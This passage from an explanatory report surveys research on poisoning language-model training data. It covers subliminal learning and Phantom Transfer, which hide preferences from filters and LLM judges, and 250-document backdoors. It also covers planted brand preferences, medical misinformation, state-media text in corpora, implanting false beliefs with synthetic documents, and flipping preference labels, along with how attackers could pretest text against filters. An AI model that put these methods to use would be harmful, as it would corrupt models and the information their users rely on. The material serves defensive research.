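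### Subliminal learning

All these screens need some sign of a problem in the data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it. A fuller account, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, and used them to fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Preferences also passed through computer code. In another version, the teacher had acquired harmful tendencies from training on insecure code. The researchers trained students on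 its reasoning about school mathematics, after removing wrong answers and any sign of bad intent. These students still gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for comparison models.

Cloud and colleagues partly explain the effect with a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from identical weights. If the teacher takes one small training step and the student then learns to imitate the teacher's output on any data, the student's weights never move against the teacher's step, and almost always move at least partly in the same direction. The theorem does not determine how far they move.

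In the experiments, preferences generally passed only between models with the same starting point. They also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably share one. A model showed no preference when the researchers put the same data in its context instead of training the model on it. This is discouraging for screening data with LLM judges, which also see the data only in their context.

The traits in these experiments were simple. Nature Asia reports that the researchers regard this as a limitation and that more work is needed to find out how models could pass on complex traits.

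*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) challenges the effect itself. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called rank. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the students' preference for wolves peaked at 50% at rank 32 and was 10% at rank 512, close to the untrained model's 9%.

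Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions, falling from 50% to 13% when they removed these for the test. Pretraining normally changes all the weights, so these results suggest that hidden signals of this kind are a smaller concern for web text than for fine-tuning data. It is unclear whether the results apply to OpenAI's models, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

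### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues adapted subliminal learning to ordinary text, and found that the teacher and student no longer needed the same starting point. They told a teacher model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love a particular target, let this show in its answers, and be as brief as possible. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. The teacher then wrote new answers to the prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers for fine-tuning chatbots.

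The researchers then removed overt references to the target. They discarded answers that contained any of a long list of words and phrases, which for the United Kingdom included "scones" and "lovely". GPT-5.1-mini, given an explanation of the attack, scored each remaining answer three times for positive sentiment towards the target. The researchers discarded any answer that scored above zero even once. What remained looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. In the pro-UK data, for example, a request to explain what an API is had the answer "A software intermediary."

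Researchers fine-tuned four student models on the resulting data and asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion". The table gives the share of answers that named the target for students trained on Gemma's data.

| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma-3-12B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
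| Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |

The average is 51%. Students trained on answers that Gemma wrote without the hidden preference named the target at most 2% of the time.

GPT-4.1 was a less effective teacher, averaging 37%. Its pro-Stalin data had almost no effect, possibly because the model would not adopt the role. Its other datasets produced rates of 90% or more in GPT-4.1 itself but only 10% to 34% in Gemma, so a shared starting point may still help.

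An attacker could not count on success with a particular target. In a further test with 30 public figures and three sizes of Gemma, the rate for Marie Curie rose by 38 to 58 percentage points, while the rates for Pablo Picasso and George Orwell did not change. The experiments also planted preferences, which are easier to convey through tone than a fact about a town's water. The test closest to planting a claim taught a small Llama model to describe itself as conscious. It did so in 56% of answers, compared with 16% after clean training.

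The attack also lowered GPT-4.1 mini's scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and a developer might notice the drop. The model scored between 23% and 36% after training on Gemma's poisoned data, compared with 56% after training on the clean version. But the developer would not have a clean version to compare with, and might blame the drop on the very short answers.

### How the defences performed

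Draganov and colleagues count 11 defences, including a control that removes 10% of the examples at random. They tested six on all four students, using Gemma's data. The "informed" versions had information that a real defender would lack. The informed word-frequency test compared the poisoned dataset with its clean counterpart, and the informed judge had a full description of the attack, including the target.

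| Defence | Average share of answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% | 56% |
| Word-frequency test | 52% |
| Word-frequency test, informed | 53% |
| LLM judge | 53% |
| LLM judge, informed | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 36% |

Random removal is very unlikely to have strengthened the attack, so differences of about five points are probably noise. Only paraphrasing clearly reduced the attack's effect, and most of the effect remained. The informed judge removed just 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target.

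The researchers tested the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 mini. Four used embeddings to look for clusters or outliers, and the student still named the target between 30% and 82% of the time. The fifth was a classifier trained on examples of the poisoned data. It identified the right class for 40% of test examples, compared with 20% for guessing. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the student still named the other targets between 34% and 56% of the time.

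Screening was unusually difficult for the defences because every example in the main datasets was poisoned, so a perfect filter would have deleted all the data. Methods that look for clusters or outliers rely on poisoned examples differing from a clean majority, which these datasets lacked.

The judge was at a further disadvantage because Draganov and colleagues had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, informed about the attack, to clean the poisoned data. It was in effect checking answers it had already approved. Informed judges did well on other covert attacks. In one test, flower names encoded the answers to multiple-choice questions, and GPT-5 removed all 1,035 encoded examples without flagging any of the 1,035 ordinary ones.

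The effect depended on the share of poisoned data rather than the absolute number of poisoned examples, which is the opposite of what earlier experiments found for backdoors. In tests with Catholicism as the target, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. More open-ended prompts also strengthened the effect. A dataset of 5,000 answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, led the student to name Catholicism more than half the time. With 5,000 moderately open prompts, the rate stayed below 20%, presumably because the teacher had less freedom in how to answer.

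Phantom Transfer is a poor method for someone who posts comments on the web, since nobody could supply 40% of a pretraining corpus that way. A contractor who supplies a complete fine-tuning dataset could use it. The developer could weaken the attack by mixing in clean data, but would need a large amount from a source they trust.

The objection from Nief and colleagues may also apply, although they tested only number sequences. Draganov and colleagues trained Gemma and OLMo with LoRA at rank 8, so it is unclear whether the preferences would transfer if a developer trained all the weights.

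### Audits of the poisoned models

Draganov and colleagues also checked whether audits of the pro-Reagan student models would reveal the attack. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another and a third grades the conversation, gave the poisoned models scores similar to those of an unpoisoned Gemma. Supplying the first words of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", gave mixed results. Simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked best. With these questions, a GPT-5 judge concluded that something was off in every audit of the poisoned models, and in 30% of audits of the unpoisoned one.

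Those audits showed that something was wrong but rarely identified what it was. The judge mentioned Reagan in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30% of those of Gemma, and none of those of the other two students. The comparison is also loose, because the unpoisoned model was always a Gemma, even when the student was a different model.

Adding a trigger made the attack harder to find. The researchers used a half-clean dataset to build a version that favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan. Under direct questioning, the judge found three of the students suspicious in at most 20% of audits, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. It still found Gemma suspicious in 80%, but none of the judge's explanations mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

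### Attackers who know the filters

Attackers who have access to a filter can test their text on it before publishing. How much this helps depends on what the filter scores. Graf and colleagues found no significant gain from testing against filters that score whole pages. In Phantom Transfer, the judge scored each short answer separately, so attackers who tested in advance could remove almost everything it would have flagged. Comment-aware filtering would expose planted comments to closer examination, but it could also give attackers a score to improve by rewording them.

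Someone who knows how a filter works can also use it to remove accurate text. The strictest filter that O'Brien and colleagues used excluded any document containing at least two terms from a list. Anyone who knew such a list could, in principle, keep an accurate page out of the corpus by posting a comment on it that contained two of the terms.

Projects such as Olmo publish their data sources and filtering tools. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could use these to refine their methods, though it is not yet clear how much this would help them. The researchers are especially concerned about models for languages with little online text.

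Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking filters for errors or bias. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it or how they evaluated the results. Graf and colleagues could measure how many planted comments survived filtering only because the Olmo developers had published their tools.

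Developers could describe a filter's design and report its error rates while keeping the exact word lists, thresholds and judge instructions private. This would make it harder for attackers to test content against the filter in advance, but it would help less when the judge is a commercial model that attackers can also use.

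## How false documents change a model during pretraining

A planted document that gets through curation and screening is one of billions in the training data, and the other documents may reinforce or undo its effect on the weights. The number of planted documents an attacker needs depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. A few hundred can train a model to react to a strange phrase, but changing how it answers questions about a subject that many other pages discuss seems to be harder.

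In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues reported the first successful poisoning of language models through 0.1% of their pretraining data. They tried to make models produce gibberish, reveal the contents of their context, comply with harmful requests, or favour one company or product over another. All the effects except compliance with harmful requests persisted through post-training. Gibberish persisted even when they poisoned only 0.001% of the data.

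It was unclear how much this mattered in practice, because an attacker would have to plant a billion tokens to make up 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus. If an attacker always needs a fixed share of the corpus, larger corpora are safer. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the share is fixed, because they trained models of every size on the same amount of text.

### 250 documents for a backdoor

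In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's data and trained each combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

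Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in each model. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the larger amount of clean text.

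Souly and colleagues tested what else affects a backdoor by resuming the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies from many points in its pretraining. In these tests, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Training software adjusts the weights after each batch of examples, and the researchers could control how they distributed the poisoned examples across batches.

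| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Poison rate, from 0.1% to 5% | Little effect among models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples |
| How often a batch contained poison | Little effect for the same number of poisoned examples |
| Share of poison within a batch | At high shares, the model needed more poisoned examples |
| Starting point: a quarter, half or almost all of the way through pretraining | Little effect, with the size of the training steps held constant |
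| Clean training afterwards | The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been spread |

The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight adjustments to learn the behaviour, so packing many poisoned examples into one batch wastes some of them. Examples that an attacker puts on the open web would rarely end up packed into the same batch.

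In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German in more than 80% of cases after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. In Phantom Transfer, the share mattered instead, so the rule does not hold for everything an attacker might plant.

It is unclear how well such backdoors survive post-training. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. But they were training directly against the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to train against. The gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted did survive post-training. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and others at Anthropic, larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors,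 although the researchers had not planted them during pretraining.

### Why a false claim may need a different number

Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger. None of their experiments tested whether 250 documents could make a model state a false claim.

A good trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so almost nothing else in the corpus trains the model to respond to it differently. A false claim about gravity competes with all the pages that explain gravity correctly. A larger corpus probably contains more of those pages, so the number of false documents needed could grow with the corpus. Few pages contradict the sentence about the town's water, so in this respect it is more like a trigger.

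Document length also matters when applying the 250-document figure to planted comments. The poisoned documents in the backdoor experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The comments in Graf and colleagues' tests averaged only about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much text. Souly and colleagues did not test the effect of length separately, so it is unclear whether an attack's success depends on the number of documents or the number of tokens.

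### Planting a preference between two brands

Graf and colleagues ran a training experiment with text that needs no trigger. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, for reasons such as safety or cost. For each pair of brands, they planted 40 of these texts in ordinary web data, so that the planted texts supplied 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, using about 40 tokens per weight.

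The researchers measured the effect with 20 other questions about the same brands. They compared the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the promoted brand with the probability it gave to the same answer with the brand names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, before and after fine-tuning the model as an assistant.

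| Model size | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150M | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260M | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709M | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At the highest poison rate, the 1.3B base model preferred the promoted brand 71.5% of the time, 19.0 points more than the clean model. A hundredth as much planted text still produced more than half of this shift. Adding more planted text eventually stopped increasing the preference, and no model preferred the brand more than 74% of the time.

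At the lowest rate, larger models shifted more. This is probably partly because they trained on more text, so the same rate meant about 26,000 planted tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. Models trained on similar amounts of planted text allow a more direct comparison. The 65M model at 0.01% and the 709M model at 0.001% each trained on roughly 270,000 planted tokens, and shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. The 150M model at 0.01% trained on about 600,000 and shifted by 16.0 points, while the 1.3B model at 0.001% trained on about 520,000 and shifted by only 11.2. The amount of planted text therefore seems to matter more than its share here too, but the match is rough and the experiment was not designed to test this.

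A preference still looks harder to plant than a backdoor. It took 420,000 tokens to reliably plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights, while 520,000 tokens shifted a preference by 11 points in a model a tenth of that size. Those 520,000 tokens would make about 10,000 short comments. Planting that many would take attempts on nearly eight million pages, by the HALFLIFE estimate.

The planted texts in the table used the labels "User" and "Assistant", which a filter could easily spot. Graf and colleagues also tried "Q" and "A", and no labels. At the 0.1% rate, the change in format made almost no difference to the 1.3B base model, which shifted by 19.3 points with the shorter labels and 18.2 points with none. A comment in ordinary prose can therefore influence a base model about as much as one that imitates a chatbot conversation.

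### What fading after fine-tuning means

Graf and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same conversations and safety examples, none of which contained planted text. At the 0.1% rate, the shift in the 1.3B model then fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift at that rate, while the two largest kept less than 15%. With unlabelled text, the 1.3B model ended up 0.3 points below the clean model, so no preference for the promoted brand remained.

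This is encouraging because the developer did not need to know about the attack. But fine-tuning may not have erased the preference from the weights. The researchers tested each base model in the format of its planted text and each fine-tuned model in a chat format, so the change of format may explain some of the drop. They also did not check whether other questions or further training would bring the preference back.

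The small shifts that remained could be noise. The fine-tuned 1.3B model shifted by 2.3 points at the lowest poison rate and 2.6 at the highest, even though the highest rate involved a hundred times as much planted text.

It would also be risky to assume that the largest commercial models lose planted preferences even more completely. Models with 1.3 billion weights are small, and Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences persisted in experiments that included models with up to 7 billion weights. The two teams used different models and training data, and it is not clear which difference explains the disagreement.

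### False medical claims

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public training corpus. They found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors, which can injure people.

At that rate, a corpus of 260 billion tokens would contain 2.6 million planted tokens, about six times as many as the 250 backdoor documents contained. The comparison does not establish the minimum amount of medical misinformation an attacker needs, which may differ between subjects. Alber and colleagues found that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common medical terms in The Pile, while the names of specific medications were among the rarest. If competition from accurate text protects a model, a false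 claim about an obscure drug should be easier to plant than one about strokes.

The researchers also proposed a defence that checks the model's answers instead of its training data. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between things, such as which drug treats which disease. Software compares the relationships in an answer with those in the graph and can flag any that the graph does not contain. Poisoning the model does not change the graph, so the check can work even if nobody knows how the false claim got into the weights.

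This defence suits medicine unusually well because specialists have already recorded many medical facts in databases. But a true statement could look suspicious if it is missing from the graph.

### How poison affects general quality

A poisoned model might also become worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this damage depends on the poison rate. They trained poisoned and clean models that were otherwise alike, tested both on the same clean text, and calculated the relative increase in perplexity:

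Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

If Δ is 0.02, the poisoned model's perplexity is 2% higher. The measurements roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. The damage is proportional to the poison rate raised to the power a, so a larger a means the damage shrinks faster as the poison rate falls. Both C and a changed with model size and during training.

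The researchers proved that the exponent a should normally be 2 if the poison changes the training objective smoothly and the clean model is already at its best. The clean model is then like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, which a small sideways push hardly raises. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, so at least one of these assumptions must fail in real training.

To explain this, Halder and colleagues analysed a much simpler statistical model that they could solve exactly. Its learning procedure limits the influence of any one example, but some of the useful information in the data comes from rare, extreme examples. A stricter limit therefore reduces the harm from poisoned examples but also discards useful information. With the best possible limit, the exponent depends on the amount of clean data per feature the model has to learn and on q, which is lower when extreme examples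 are more common. The table gives the exponents and, for q = 2, the effect of reducing the poison rate by a factor of 100.

| Case | Exponent a | Fall in damage when q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Little clean data per feature | q ÷ (q + 2) | To a tenth |
| Plenty of clean data per feature | 2 − 2 ÷ q | To a hundredth |
| Smooth case, for comparison | 2 | To a ten-thousandth |

A single poisoned example can dominate a feature that has little clean data, and lowering the poison rate only reduces how many features are dominated. Plentiful clean data dilutes the poison in every feature. Halder and colleagues argue that a similar mechanism operates in language models, but this part of the theory rests on assumptions about training that they have not yet established.

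The power law is compatible with the finding that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor at every model size, because the two results concern different outcomes. A backdoored model can write normally until the trigger appears, so Δ can be close to zero even when the backdoor works perfectly. Halder and colleagues also used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, because they wanted to measure general damage.

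Their simple model may help explain the constant number of poisoned documents. A trigger resembles a feature with almost no clean data, so adding clean text about other things does not dilute the poison, whereas a well-covered subject resembles a feature with plenty of clean data. This is only an analogy, since the theory does not model triggers or factual claims.

### State media in real training data

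In all these experiments, researchers planted the text themselves. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead examined slanted text that was already on the web. Their *Nature* paper, *State media control influences large language models*, combines six studies, five of which focus on China.

The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl, for long passages matching these articles. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of those searched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

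Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of those domains would have missed most of the copied text.

The matched documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This ratio somewhat overstates the dominance of state media, because it counts state media text copied anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers also searched for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio was 12 to 1.

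Developers keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised state media. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of it, and gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Like the results of DFRLab's completion test, this is good evidence that the models had trained on such text. The percentages don't apply to state media as a whole, because the researchers chose phrases that models were likely to remember.

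To test whether this material changes a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen little Chinese. They trained separate versions on government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, and Chinese web text that did not match state media, then fine-tuned each on English instructions. GPT-4o compared the Chinese answers of the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles with those of the original model, and judged the trained version's more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect.

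Some of the changes were large. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes. The answer from a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

This slant remained after fine-tuning, unlike most of the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models, possibly because the fine-tuning was in English and the test in Chinese. The scripted articles also came at the end of pretraining, and Waight and colleagues warn that later examples probably affect the weights more than earlier ones. In a commercial model, 6,400 articles scattered through a huge corpus might have much less effect. The researchers also used LoRA instead of training all the weights. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but say they do not know how closely their training resembles that of commercial models.

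The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to languages with similar writing, such as Japanese. One way to look for the same influence in commercial models is therefore to ask them about China in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing each answer's original language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

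Language models then judged answers from a wider range of models. The share of Chinese answers judged more favourable ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The researchers found the same pattern with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party.

Waight and colleagues examined 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourably models tended to describe its government and institutions in that language, compared with English.

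This last result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. People who write in a country's language may also think better of the country than people who write about it in English. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. The argument is stronger for China, where they also found the text in a training corpus and showed that it can change a model, than for the other 37 countries, where they have only the correlation.

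The researchers also believe that the influence so far has been unintentional. Governments wrote this material mainly for human readers, and developers collected it along with the rest of the web. The study is therefore evidence of what slanted text in a corpus can do, not of successful LLM grooming. Governments could still learn from it that publishing large amounts of free, consistently worded text may influence chatbots.

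Most of the commercial models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, one of its authors, has described a replication with models that were current when the paper came out, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All of them still answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

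In the replication, the researchers left out questions that a model refused to answer, while the original study included them, according to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the results for different models are based on somewhat different sets of questions.

The newer models also completed many more of the state media phrases than the older ones, but some of this increase may come from changes in the test, which the project's page *Memorization Evidence* lists. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without commentary, let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and counted a match anywhere in the answer. They rescored the older models' answers the same way, but those answers were shorter and so had fewer places for a match. Comparing kinds of text within each model avoids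 this problem, and the newer models still completed state media phrases at least as often as phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages.

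## False information in fine-tuning data, preference labels and user feedback

Post-training uses three kinds of data, which give an attacker different amounts of control. Supervised examples pair a request with an answer that the model learns to imitate, so an attacker who supplies one can write the false statement in full. Preference pairs contain two answers to the same request and a label for the better one. An attacker can reward a false answer just by swapping the label. Ratings are the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that people give a chatbot's answers, so a user who wants to reward a false answer must first get the chatbot to write it.

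### Who supplies the data

The datasets for the chat version of Olmo 3 contain 2,152,112 supervised examples and 259,922 preference pairs, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) attributes 302,406 of the supervised examples to WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and 7,132 to OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. Other models wrote many of the rest, and a slant in one of those models could carry over to Olmo 3, as the preferences in Phantom Transfer did. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on ChatGPT's answers in training.

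In Dolma 3's web data, 250 planted items would be one in every 39 million documents. They would be one in about 8,600 of the supervised examples and one in about 1,000 of the preference pairs. The backdoor experiments found that the number of poisoned examples usually mattered more than their share of the data. But post-training examples also come last in training and have the same form as the answers the finished assistant will give. They have little competition, because two million examples spread across every subject are unlikely to include a second one about a particular town's water.

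### How much text it takes to implant a false fact

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to accept something false, for example to see how it behaves in a situation they cannot stage. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared ways of doing this and found that synthetic document fine-tuning worked best. In this method, one model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the false claim as true, and researchers train another model on them.

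The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model that had already been post-trained. They sorted the facts by plausibility.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
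| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

A full run used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one.

The researchers also tried 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The models' answers usually began to agree with the false fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. At 10,000, agreement was high on simple questions about the subtle errors and the events that the training data covered. The egregious errors needed more documents, and agreement with them kept rising up to 40,000. A few million tokens is several times the 420,000 used to plant a backdoor, which fits the idea that a false claim has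 to overcome what the model has already learned.

Apparent credibility made little difference. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and the models learned the false fact about equally well. A model therefore can't be relied on to discount text from dubious sources. Whether the documents stated the fact directly and agreed with each other mattered more. This supports what O'Brien and colleagues suspected, that scattered errors do not produce a coherent false belief.

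The figure of 2,000 to 10,000 documents is not a threshold for real attacks. Half the documents in the full runs were about a single fact, and the training came at the very end, whereas an attacker's documents would be mixed with millions of others. The experiments also used documents, while supervised data is usually conversations. Synthetic conversations worked as well as documents when the model trained on both sides of the conversation, but less well when it trained only on the assistant's replies, as is standard.

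### Recited or believed

A model might repeat a false sentence when asked about it directly but ignore it otherwise. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested in three ways how deeply the model had learned each fact.

The researchers checked whether the model used the false fact in other tasks. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, had to write software for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They also challenged the model by telling it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asking it to find the error in a text containing the false fact, and having another model argue against the fact over several turns.

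In the remaining test, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish true from false statements using the numbers the model computes internally. They then applied the probes to the implanted facts.

When the researchers put facts only in the model's instructions, the model applied them to other tasks but often gave them up when challenged. Direct edits to the weights mostly failed. Facts implanted with synthetic documents usually carried over to other tasks and held up under challenge, except for some of the egregious ones. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In tests on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference to how often it gave the false answer.

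In a stricter version of the probe test, on a smaller Llama model, the researchers searched for any signal that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. They found one for most of the falsehoods, but for none of the events after the end of the training data and only two of the five earlier events. The test would probably also miss the sentence about the town's water, because it is recent and plausible.

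A language model graded the answers, and the researchers excluded those it found ambiguous, so the scores may overstate how consistently the models held to the false facts. Fine-tuning also made the models tend to bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations, which could help a tester. Asking the models whether they held any surprising beliefs often revealed the subject too, partly because the synthetic documents repeatedly called the fact surprising, which a careful attacker could avoid.

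### Claims learned in training and claims read in context

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for each fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would accept any fact placed in a labelled field of its standing instructions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in that field, and then tested the model on facts it had not been trained on.

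Sutradhar and Roger's main measure is the belief rate, the share of responses that act on the false fact and never mention the instructions as its source, even in the model's reasoning. A response that begins "the provided facts state" counts as a failure. They use "believe" only to mean that a model behaves as if the fact were true.

In one experiment, they trained on 40 facts, varied the number of documents for each, and tested 80 other facts.

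| Documents per training fact | Belief rate | Acts on the new fact, whether or not it cites the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 8% | 30% |
| 1 | 21% | 44% |
| 10 | 21% | 46% |
| 100 | 28% | 56% |
| 500 | 32% | 57% |

The paper's text gives 8% as the rate for one document per fact, but its table shows that this is the original model's rate. The model never trained on the 80 facts in the test, so these figures measure how well it learned a general habit of accepting whatever the field contains, not how many documents it takes to plant one particular claim. Increasing the variety of facts helped much more than adding documents. With 100 documents per fact, training on 100 different facts raised the belief rate on simple questions from 9% to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%.

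The original model often went along with a false fact in its instructions but usually mentioned where the fact came from. Models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a single fact presented it as their own knowledge, and were more likely to stick to it when a user twice told them they were wrong. The researchers also used a technique that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared when the original model processed answers based on a false fact, but not when a model trained on that fact did.

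Claims in a model's context therefore tend to come with a visible source and some sign of doubt, which claims from training lack. But training can also change how a model treats what it reads. After fine-tuning on the labelled field, the model sometimes asserted a new false fact as established knowledge, invented supporting details and dismissed the truth as outdated. Bad fine-tuning data could in principle also make a chatbot trust web pages more, although Sutradhar and Roger did not test this.

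### What a false label rewards

A preference label contains no facts of its own. It affects the model through a score, which developers call a reward. A common method assumes that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(reward of A) ÷ (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

Suppose ten people compare a true and a false answer about the town's water, and nine prefer the true one. The rewards that best fit their labels differ by the natural logarithm of 9 ÷ 1, or about 2.2, in favour of the true answer. Each flipped label moves one vote from the true answer to the false one, so five flips are enough to reverse the majority.

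| Labels | True answer marked better | False answer marked better | Reward of true answer minus reward of false answer |
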